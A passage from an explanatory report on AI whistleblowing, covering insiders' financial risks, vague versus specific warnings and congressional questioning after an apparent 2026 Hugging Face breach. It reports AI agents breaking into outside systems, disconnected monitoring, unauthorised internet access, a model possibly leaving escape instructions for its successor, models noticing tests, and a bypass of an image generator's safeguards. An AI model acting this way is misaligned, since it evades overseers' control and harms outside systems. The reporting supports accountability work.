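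If she had kept her job, she would have received $800,000 in salary and $800,000 in shares by the time of the judgment. She has earned $300,000 and spent $150,000, which leaves her $1.45 million behind. If she loses, she also never gets the last $400,000 of shares. If she wins, the company must take her back, repay her legal fees and give her *back pay*, which is the pay she lost minus what she earned elsewhere.

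| Result after two years | What the company pays her | Compared with keeping her job |
|---|---|---|
| Ana loses | Nothing | $1.85 million worse off |
| Back pay, without the shares | $650,000 | $800,000 worse off |
| Double back pay, without the shares | $1.15 million | $300,000 worse off |
| Back pay, including the shares | $1.45 million | Even |
| Double back pay, including the shares | $2.75 million | $1.3 million better off |

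Ana would gain more from persuading the court to count her shares ($800,000, even without doubling) than from doubling back pay that leaves them out ($500,000). An insider should therefore ask a lawyer early how courts treat unvested shares under the law they plan to use. Some federal laws offer double back pay, but only for certain disclosures. To qualify, Ana would need to have first reported a suspected securities violation to the SEC under the Dodd-Frank Act, or to have been trying to stop fraud against the government under the False Claims Act.

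Even under the most generous rule in the table, she would need about a 59% chance of winning to break even on average. She might also not want the job back, since the people she accused could still be leading her team.

The timing of these costs may hurt Ana more than their total. If her household spends $10,000 a month and her lawyer wants $60,000 in the first nine months, she needs $150,000 in cash before her new salary starts. Her vested shares won't help unless somebody lets her sell them. Kenny and Fotaki's interviews suggest that this sort of pressure pushes whistleblowers to settle. Some were disappointed afterwards to find that their employer hadn't admitted anything or apologised.

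### Disclosing, resigning or keeping quiet

Ana could also have resigned and published a general warning. If she had started at the same non-profit the next day, she would have been certain to lose $1.52 million, made up of $1.2 million in shares and $320,000 in salary over two years. Jacob Coxon accepted a loss of this kind when he gave up equity to leave Anthropic.

If a specific disclosure carries a one-in-three chance of dismissal, with no compensation afterwards, her expected loss is about $620,000, less than half the cost of resigning. But she loses $1.85 million if the company does fire her, and she may reasonably care more about that possibility than about the average. The chance of dismissal would probably be lower for an anonymous report to the Attorney General and higher for a newspaper story.

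An insider who resigns also chooses the date, can line up a job first, and reveals nothing that the company could call confidential. If a rival matched her old pay and shares, the warning would cost her very little. The company would also find it harder to accuse her of a leak, as OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in 2026. But she loses her access to the evidence and usually any claim for wrongful dismissal, and no recipient can check her statement.

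Staying silent does an insider no harm at first, and someone with young children and a visa may have no better option for now. The risk grows if something goes wrong. Investigators may ask who knew about a skipped test, and an employee who approved a false statement about it could face personal liability. Waiting also makes a later disclosure less convincing, because the company will ask why someone so worried said nothing for a year. An insider who isn't ready to act can at least ask a lawyer which deadlines apply.

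### Awards and defence funds

In the United States, the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, and the SEC's programme pays 10% to 30%. An AI insider could qualify under the Act if a developer lied about safety testing to win a federal contract, and under the SEC's programme if it misled investors. Neither pays for revealing a danger if no law has been broken.

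California's SB 53 offers whistleblowers no award, and one of the usual size would not achieve much. The largest penalty under the law is $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, less than one year of Ana's salary. Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower under the False Claims Act could expect about $140,000, which is more than 20 years of the average income loss in their study but less than Ana's legal fees.

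Critics say awards attract weak claims, which waste the time of officials and innocent companies. An early draft of the same study (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) gave this view some support, because only 30% of the cases ended in a settlement. But that figure can't show whether awards caused the weak claims, since people also bring hopeless cases when there is no award.

The 2021 version tested this by comparing parts of the United States where three appeals-court decisions had increased whistleblowers' potential rewards with parts where they had not. Where rewards rose, the number of lawsuits grew by 6.9%. The government investigated the average case 36.5% longer, whereas it should have dismissed more cases quickly if greed had mainly produced bad claims. The shares of cases that it joined and that ended in settlement each rose by about 3%. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to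 report inside the company first. Spagnolo and Nyreröd's *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* reviews the wider research on rewards and likewise calls it "rather encouraging".

Those findings concern fraud, where investigators can eventually check an accusation against the accounts. A reward for warnings about AI risk in general would be much easier to abuse, because anyone can predict a catastrophe. Paying only for confirmed facts, such as a company's failure to run a test it had promised, would address this and encourage insiders to make specific disclosures. Offering a percentage of the fine also gives an insider a reason to wait while the violation grows. When a dangerous model is on sale, a reward that starts at a fixed sum and shrinks with delay would be safer.

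A defence fund pays an insider's bills as they arrive but offers no reward, so it gives people little reason to invent a claim. Such help is rare. Of the 48 people who told Kenny and Fotaki whether they had received help with legal fees, 21 had, but only three had received it from a non-profit. AI insiders may do somewhat better, since the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the Right to Warn group without charge and AIWI offers grants towards legal and other costs.

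In Ana's case, a grant or loan of $150,000 would replace less than a tenth of what she stands to lose, but it would cover her household and legal expenses for the nine months without pay. The fund would have to decide before anyone had confirmed her claim, and without seeing confidential files. It could rely on her lawyer's assessment and pay the lawyer directly. It should also publish its donors' names, because the company will probably suggest that a competitor paid for the disclosure.

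## When an insider has only a general warning to give

Some insiders believe that their company, or the whole industry, is heading for disaster but have no specific failure to report, such as a skipped test or a broken promise. Some of them resign and state their concerns publicly. The best-known of these statements differ widely in how much checkable detail they contain.

### Leike, Sharma and Hitzig

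Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team until he resigned in May 2024, wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He made clear which way he thought the company was moving, but he named no model, date or rule.

Another complaint in the same thread was easier to check. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI had publicly promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem his team was working on, so a director could have asked how much the team had received.

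On 9 February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted the letter explaining his resignation to colleagues. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises, and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

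Colleagues who had sat in the same meetings may have known exactly which pressures Sharma meant, but nobody else could, so Anthropic had no allegation to answer. In its statement to CNN, the company thanked him for his work and noted that he had not been its head of safety.

Two days after Sharma's post, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay about one decision, the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that people had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, OpenAI had said that it would label advertisements and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig worried that the company would eventually break those promises, because advertising would give it "strong incentives to override its own rules", but she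 didn't accuse it of having already done so.

Hitzig alleged no breach, but she gave her readers something specific to monitor. A consumer regulator can test every few months whether ChatGPT labels its advertisements and whether its answers favour the advertisers. She could make her case without revealing secrets because OpenAI had announced both the decision and the promises. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee made a similarly concrete objection to Google's sale of cloud services to agencies within the US Department of Homeland Security. A reader can check whether Google has those customers, even if serving them breaks no law.

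### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

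He made six points in the thread that followed, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprints:

- AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.
- The people building them sincerely believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and many senior people said so in private while sounding calmer in the press.
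- Many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they kept racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.
- A private company should not be taking this gamble on its own.
- American laboratories might now agree to slow down together, but preventing a global race could require a temporary ban on making models more capable.
- Researchers should use the moment to demand different conditions.

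Most of this is prediction or opinion. The second point is a factual claim about what executives say in private, and a legislature could test it by questioning them under oath. But Coxon didn't say who had spoken to him or when, so the legislature wouldn't know whom to call.

His announcement drew more than 115 million views within about a day. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so fewer people read it than that. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that total with 6.1 million views for Leike's post and about a million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours.

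Coxon gave up shares to leave Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* that employees must stay six months before any shares vest, and he had been there for four. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up that much money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

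In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, since a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead.

This seems to conflict with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, but his Wall Street Journal interview, as Common Dreams summarises it, helps explain why he said so. Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, but had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together. He was judging the companies by that standard, which none of them had promised to meet.

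### Hubinger's reply and the sceptics

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on *alignment* (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

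Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves until they became superintelligent, a process he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. An official who read only the 10% figure might have wanted to take Anthropic's products off the market that week, but Hubinger gave no reason to do that.

In some ways Hubinger disclosed more than Coxon did. Coxon, a pretraining researcher, was partly judging other people's work in saying that the company wasn't ready for superintelligence, whereas Hubinger was describing his own. Anthropic could also refute his claim that it lacked a plan by publishing one. But he and his colleagues corroborated only a belief held inside the company, because Coxon hadn't described an event that they could confirm.

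President Trump dismissed warnings of this kind as a "hoax" that month. Other critics suspected that the warnings were a sales technique. In PBS's *Doom Trolling*, broadcast in June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that AI company heads were misleading people when they warned of catastrophe from their own products. That objection applies better to an executive preparing to sell shares than to a researcher who has just given up his.

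The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes the more useful criticism that Hubinger's number is a personal estimate, and that nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened. Many serious researchers put the probability far lower, and some put it near zero because they don't expect AI to make the leap he describes. Fortune (August 2024) named Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the research leaders who thought the danger overhyped and human-level AI still decades away. Progress since then has made "decades" much harder to defend. But nothing in Coxon's thread or Hubinger's reply would help an outsider decide whether 10% is a better estimate than 1%.

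### Coxon's testimony in New York

Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear while members considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The session lasted ten hours. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers, and CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* includes video coverage.

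Coxon told the Council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in human extinction. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies move fast and fix things later, which works for a photo-sharing app but not for technology this powerful. He also called the companies extremely reckless given the stakes, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. Neither account mentions a test a company skipped or a rule it broke.

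Menin asked the companies' representatives to quantify the risk in the worst case. Shane Cahill of Meta said he didn't have the precise framework in front of him. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was acceptable. Menin called this answer "flippant at best".

But Dwyer also said that developers should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that they can keep them under human control. This was probably the most useful sentence of the exchange, because a council member can ask OpenAI for the document that makes this case for its newest model, while no file will show whether the probability of catastrophe is 1% or 20%. An insider who knew that no such document existed could now compare the company's conduct with that public statement.

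### The complaint that there is nothing to investigate

Casey Newton made the standard complaint about general warnings in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the day the Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024. He wrote that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed. In his view, people who sign such letters fail to connect their worries about a company to its products and decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like.

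Newton found only one specific complaint in the New York Times article about the signatories. Daniel Kokotajlo told the newspaper that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. He appears to have been referring to the test in India, and Microsoft later withdrew its denial about that test, so the complaint was stronger than it looked at the time.

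Newton also expected the letter to confirm whatever readers already thought about AI safety. People who feared extinction would be glad that some insiders took the risk seriously, and people who didn't would see more proof that the "doomers" had no evidence. If he is right, a general warning mostly strengthens existing opinions. A confirmed fact can change the mind of someone who would rather not believe it.

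Landymore was harsher about motives, writing that safety resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving, or for the start-up they are about to join. That doesn't fit Sharma, who planned to study poetry, or Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry. But readers are bound to speculate about motives when a statement is vague, because it gives them little to judge except its author. A specific disclosure lets them check evidence such as a log.

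### Why a warning may have to stay general

A danger can exist without anyone breaking a rule. Coxon's argument was about competition. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of two companies believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it builds superintelligence first and 20% if its rival does. Each then has a reason to race. If both slowed down, the chance might fall to 5%, which both would prefer, but neither can make that happen alone. Everyone at both companies could keep every promise, and an investigator who read all their files would find no wrongdoing.

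Competition can also lead a lab to change its own rules. The Next Web notes that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy that had applied regardless of what its rivals did. An insider who objects to such a change has no violation to report, but can still quote both versions and say what the new one allows that the old one didn't.

Newton accepted that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain why the 2024 letter contained so little. Such agreements are a good explanation for a vague public statement, but not for withholding the details from an official whom the law allows the insider to tell. The public also can't assume that the details were withheld from officials, since an insider who posts three cautious paragraphs on X may also have sent twelve pages to an attorney general.

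When Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind, he wrote publicly in *Career update* that it had become much harder to get papers approved and that leadership did not share his beliefs. He said he had given colleagues a fuller account, including suggestions for improvement, but saw no compelling public interest in publishing the specifics. That was a reasonable choice for a dispute about publishing research. It would be harder to defend if the specifics concerned a danger to people outside the company and his colleagues had done nothing about it.

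Publishing details can also be dangerous. Someone in Coxon's position might have strong evidence that AI is about to improve very quickly, such as a new training method that gets the same result with half the computing power. Publishing the method would give every competitor the same advantage and speed up the race the insider wants to slow. That is a strong reason not to post the evidence on X, but only a weak reason to withhold it from a government specialist who would see it in confidence.

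The last defence is that many similar warnings together are evidence. Since 2023 the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Leike, Sharma and Coxon have all left leading laboratories with warnings about where AI is heading. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of these companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Coxon's claim that insiders are worried is therefore much more credible than if he had been alone.

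It is harder to tell how many insiders share the fear. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers, and 50 at one and 500 at the other expect a catastrophe. Either company could easily have three alarmed resignations in a year. The number of resignations wouldn't show which company had more worried researchers, but an anonymous survey of the whole staff would.

Inferring what is true from what insiders believe is even harder. They have seen unreleased models, so their opinions deserve more weight than a stranger's. But they read the same papers, talk to one another and tend to join these companies because they already think AI is extremely important, so their opinions are far from independent.

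### What a general warning can achieve

Coxon's warning got politicians' attention. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Solender (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency" in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

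Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI then joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused the training of its most capable models. On 29 September, leading executives signed an accord on model safety with President Trump.

The resignation was only one cause of all this. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, companies disclosed further break-ins during September, and Coxon wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between laboratories more likely. His general warning probably had such an effect partly because other people had already documented specific incidents, so anyone who doubted that AI agents could escape their developers' control could read about agents that had done it.

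Another explanation for the reaction, from Lichtenberg, is that by September the public had turned against the industry for other reasons, particularly data centres. In one poll, 77% were worried about electricity rates. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right, and the smaller audiences for Leike's and Sharma's posts don't mean their evidence was weaker.

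A general warning is best suited to people who write rules. Legislators can impose new requirements on a company without proving that it did something wrong. The New York bills would require outside approval of some AI systems before anyone deploys them in the city, let people harmed by AI sue developers, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines. Testimony that competition pushes careful people to take risks is relevant to all three.

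A public warning can also bring out people who know more. Hubinger, Marks and Benton spoke up within about two days of Coxon's post. Before the New York hearing, Menin encouraged current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Someone who has seen a test skipped may find it easier to call Menin's office after watching Coxon testify.

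But attention doesn't reliably produce binding rules. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in mid-September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do it quickly. By the end of the month, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. The accord with Trump was voluntary, so a company could withdraw once the public lost interest.

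### What it cannot achieve

An investigator needs an event to investigate. If a state attorney general had read Coxon's thread and wanted to help, they would have had no test to ask about, no date range for a subpoena and no decision to attribute to anyone. They could have demanded every safety record from both companies, but the companies' lawyers would have objected, with some justification, that this was a fishing expedition.

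The Hugging Face breach gave officials far more detail to act on. In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, due by 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). In one, they asked whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. OpenAI can answer yes or no, and its own records could later show that the answer was false.

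General warnings don't reliably earn legal protection either. Coxon posted publicly, alleged no breach of law, and worked in pretraining, so even California's SB 53 would probably not have covered him. This mattered less because he had already resigned, but an employee who posted a similar thread and hoped to keep their job would be taking a much greater risk.

### How to make a general concern more precise

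An insider can make a structural concern much more useful without revealing any secrets. A good first step is to give a probability and state the event, period and conditions it applies to. Hubinger gave an event (AI kills all humans), a period (the next decade) and a number (more than 10%), though "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 90%. Coxon told the Council that loss of control was more likely than not "on the current path", which is a condition, but he gave no date. He also said only that loss of control "could" end in extinction, but a listener might wrongly conclude that he had put the chance of extinction above 50%.

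Breaking the estimate into parts helps a sceptic see which part they disagree with. An insider might think there is a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2036, a 50% chance that nobody will know how to control it by then, and a 40% chance that everyone dies if both happen. These invented figures multiply to 12%. A critic who thinks superintelligence is decades away will dispute the 60%, while one who trusts the companies' engineers will dispute the 50%. The two critics need different evidence, which they couldn't tell from the 12% alone.

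Next, the insider should name the missing safeguard, such as a particular law, test or outside inspector, because a legislator cannot draft a bill from "We are not ready." Joe Benton and another researcher, Josh Engels, did this in September 2026 when they pointed to the lack of law on incident reporting. Anyone can check such a point by reading the statutes, without seeing company documents.

An insider can also sharpen a general warning by reading the statutes. California already requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the law defines them narrowly, and Congress had passed no national equivalent. An insider could therefore write, "No federal law requires a company to tell anyone when its agents reach the internet without permission." A legislative aide can confirm that claim and start drafting a bill the same day.

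The insider should also say what would change their mind. A forecast of extinction is almost useless as a test, because nobody would be left to learn from it if it came true, so the insider should pick an earlier sign. Coxon told Axios that models now know when people are testing them and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact" of working with them. An insider with that worry could say how often models would have to behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use to ease it. A company that disagreed could then make that comparison.

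Finally, the insider should say whether they saw a breach and what they were in a position to see. Coxon said he had seen none, but only in an interview the day after his post, so many people read "neither company is acting responsibly" without knowing that. It would have been better to say it in the thread itself. His denial covered only four months at Anthropic, so it doesn't rule out breaches on the company's other teams. An insider who did see a breach and plans to report it confidentially should leave this statement out, because a false denial would be dishonest and the company would quote it against them later.

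A researcher leaving the company that makes Kestrel 3, the invented model, might put all this together as follows:

> *Illustration:* I trained models here for two years. I did not see the company break a safety promise, but I had no access to its weapons tests. If companies continue at the present pace, I think there is roughly a 10% chance that people permanently lose control of an AI system by the end of 2035. That is my judgement, not a measurement. No outside body can stop a company from training a model it can't control, and I want the legislature to create one that can. I would halve my estimate if independent testers planted 100 kinds of misbehaviour in a new model and the developer's monitors caught at least 95, even when the model suspected a test.

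This is still a general statement of concern, and an attorney general couldn't open a case with it. But a legislator can see which power the researcher wants a new body to have, and a reporter can ask the company whether it has ever run such a test and how many of the 100 its monitors caught. A current employee may know the answer.

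## What happened after documented disclosures

The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in the year to September 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to Orrick InfoBytes (2026), a law firm's news service. Outten & Golden put the number of whistleblower tips at about 27,000. No agency can investigate that many, so what happens to a disclosure depends partly on how its recipient handles it.

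### What a careful recipient does

Suppose the disclosure about Kestrel 3, the invented model, reaches a state attorney general's office in the same week as 40 others. An official could sort them by how soon somebody might get hurt and how easily the office can check the claim. The Kestrel 3 report would go to the top, because the model is on sale and the check only requires comparing two identifiers. Sorting by how alarming each report sounds would put the most dramatic writers first.

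Vague reports need a reply. Someone who writes only "the new model is dangerous and nobody is listening" may have a log and not realise that anyone wants it. Asking "Which model, and what did you see?" takes a minute.

The official then looks for corroboration. It's safest to order the company to preserve its records, then collect them, and only then interview the head of testing, who might otherwise tailor an answer to what the office doesn't yet know. Two records from different teams are stronger evidence than two from the same team. The testing team wrote the Kestrel 3 results file and the deployment team wrote the release log, so anyone hiding the mismatch would have to alter both. Before reaching a conclusion, the official should ask the company for any innocent explanation and check it as carefully as the accusation.

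An official questioning an anonymous source should ask open questions, such as "What did the results file show?" A leading question, such as "Did it show that the team tested an older version?", gives a bluffer the answer. The official can also ask for a non-public detail to check later, such as how the file is laid out. If a second source comes forward, the official shouldn't tell either one what the other said, because their accounts would no longer be independent. The most important questions should go in the first message, since the source might never open the inbox again.

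The office can protect the source by sharing their explanation of how they know only with the investigators who need it. If a fact points to one employee, investigators should try to find it another way before using it, perhaps during a routine inspection. That takes time, so when people could get hurt this week, the office may have to use the revealing fact anyway, and it should warn the source first.

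Recipients often can't share their findings, but they can usually tell the source whether they have opened a case, passed it to another office or closed it. A reason for closing it is especially useful because the source may be able to correct a mistake. For example, if the official writes that the identifiers match, the source might reply that the official compared the June file instead of the May one.

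A whistleblower can keep helping investigators after the first report. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one who identified witnesses and documents and helped staff prepare subpoenas.

### Frances Haugen's Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on election-related misinformation at Facebook, left in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal research and staff discussions. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories that September, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled investors. In early October she identified herself on television, and two days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee.

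The documents Haugen disclosed contained figures that Facebook's own researchers had collected. In one presentation, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook couldn't plausibly deny that it knew about these findings, but it could still dispute what they meant. It published two of the presentations with its own notes and argued that the newspaper had misread small surveys, in which many struggling teenagers said that Instagram helped.

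Another of her disclosures was easier to judge. The documents described a system called cross-check, which gave millions of prominent users special treatment under Facebook's content rules. Facebook had told its Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its content decisions, that the system affected only a small number of decisions. The Board could check this by comparing what Facebook had told it with what Facebook's staff had written to one another. In October 2021 the Board concluded that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and in December 2022 it recommended changes to the system.

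Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the Journal's story about teenagers. Haugen's disclosures weren't the only pressure on the company, since 44 attorneys general had asked it in May to drop the plan. In October 2023 dozens of states sued Meta, formerly Facebook, over harm to young users. The Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. By the end of 2024 the SEC had announced no case based on Haugen's complaints.

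### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator in his own time. The generator, later called Copilot Designer, used OpenAI's DALL-E 3. On 1 December 2023 he told Microsoft that he had found a way round the model's safeguards, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then published an open letter urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model, but took the letter down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

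In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. He said he had spent three months urging the company to withdraw Designer until it had better safeguards. By then he had examples that anyone could understand. When he asked for pictures of a "car accident", for instance, the program sometimes added sexualised women, although Microsoft offered the app as suitable for all ages.

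CNBC reporters could enter the same prompts and see the results. Two days after their first story, they found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts it mentioned, including "pro-choice", which had produced violent images of demons. Similar prompts about car crashes still produced pictures of women in revealing clothes.

OpenAI said that the technique in Jones's first report did not get round its safety systems, and readers had no way to tell who was right. Outsiders could check the March examples without trusting either side. Most insiders at AI companies don't have evidence that can be checked this way. A reporter can't reproduce a missing entry in a private log, for example.

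A company can also respond to specific examples by fixing only those examples. Microsoft could block a handful of phrases without changing whatever made the model add sexual content to innocent requests. Jones had asked for much more, but an insider in his position could also request a broader test that blocking ten words would barely affect, such as running 500 ordinary prompts and publishing how many of the images break the company's own rules.

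### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024 the Washington Post published a letter to the SEC from OpenAI whistleblowers who had already filed a formal complaint. They alleged that the company's severance, non-disclosure and employee agreements were illegally restrictive (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). They said the agreements required staff, among other things, to waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

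An SEC lawyer could check these allegations without knowing anything about AI, by comparing the agreements with the rule that forbids companies to impede contact with the agency. The SEC had the power to act on the complaint and had already punished similar conduct in January 2024, when it fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million over settlement terms that discouraged clients from contacting the agency.

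Five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to OpenAI on 22 July. Their letter followed the complaint and reports of rushed testing, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. The senators asked whether the company would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research and whether it enforced contract terms that could deter staff from raising concerns, according to CryptoSlate's *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter*.

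OpenAI answered the senators within about ten days. Sam Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and that it had cancelled the non-disparagement terms. But the 2023 promise covered only the problem assigned to the Superalignment team, while company-wide safety work could include filtering spam. If the senators had quoted the original promise and asked how many computing hours the Superalignment team had received each month, OpenAI would have found it harder to answer with a different promise.

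Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to OpenAI, citing the allegation that it had rushed its tests of GPT-4o. He set a deadline of 15 August, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki. A company spokesperson had already told the Post that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In a separate letter, Warren and Trahan brought up the threat to departing employees' shares.

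OpenAI had already promised in May, after press coverage, to drop its exit terms, so the complaint can't be the reason it did. The SEC doesn't normally confirm its investigations, and by the end of 2025 it had announced no case against OpenAI over the agreements.

### Turning reported facts into questions

On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI 23 questions about the Hugging Face breach. Casar (2026) drew on statements from the companies and on press reports, some of which probably relied on insiders. The table compares three of the questions with Casar's (2026) description of OpenAI's answers, which came on 31 August, a week late.

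| Known or reported beforehand | What Casar asked | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters reported that somebody or something had disconnected monitoring in earlier tests | Describe each case | It neither confirmed nor denied the cases |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to classify models by risk | At what level did OpenAI classify these models, on what date, who did it, and were the required safeguards in place before the test began? | None |
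| Agents had reached the open internet without permission | About how many times? | A footnote mentioned earlier activity in May and June but gave no number |

Each question required a list, a date, a name or a number, so Casar could see at once what was missing. He gave OpenAI until 15 September to provide the missing information.

OpenAI had instead pointed him to its own report and to the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. These gave many details, including that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. But Casar noted that the investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, whereas agents had begun using the message board in May. The outside investigation therefore couldn't answer questions about the earlier events, which it had no permission to examine.

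By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, which partly answered the question about numbers. Casar's letters may have encouraged this, but the company was also under pressure from many others. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, had asked on 9 September for a list of every incident in which agents escaped containment. He based the request on an OpenAI employee's remark, quoted in Time, that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The remark included no incident, date or model, so it was vague on its own, but Blumenthal made it useful by asking the company for those details.

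He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. An insider who knew the answers could learn from these questions which facts a senator wants and whom to call.

In his sixth question, Casar asked OpenAI whether anyone had warned it of the risk of such an incident. OpenAI's reply didn't mention the two employees who had emailed executives about poor monitoring. When Casar listed the unanswered questions in September, he left this one out, perhaps because he had no reason to suspect an omission. After The New York Times reported on the emails at the end of that month, he could point to the omission in his next letter because both his question and OpenAI's reply were in writing.

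Anthropic met the 24 August deadline for answering its letter from Casar. It said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. By Anthropic's account, the earliest incident occurred in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Casar (2026) replied by asking which period, models and kinds of test the review covered, because a reader can't tell without those details whether three is the whole count. He also pointed out that Anthropic had started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

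He also criticised Anthropic for not saying how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted boundaries in the past year. He repeated a question that an engineer could answer in one sentence: had anyone noticed strange network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the logs?

Some of Casar's questions were weaker. He asked both companies to commit to safeguards that would "guarantee" no repeat, which no engineer could honestly promise, and then counted their silence as a failure to answer. He also sent 23 questions, many in several parts, which let a company answer the easy ones at length. If he had sent only the five that needed just a number, date or name, it would have been much more obvious when OpenAI avoided one.

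Casar's bigger problem was that he and his co-signatories belonged to the minority party in the House, so they couldn't call a hearing or issue a subpoena. In August The Next Web noted that only one formal request to OpenAI had a committee's backing, the House Homeland Security Committee's request for a briefing. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues asked the Speaker of the House to arrange hearings at which AI chief executives would testify under oath. Members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee also wrote to Altman in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

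### The letter about the dismissed researchers

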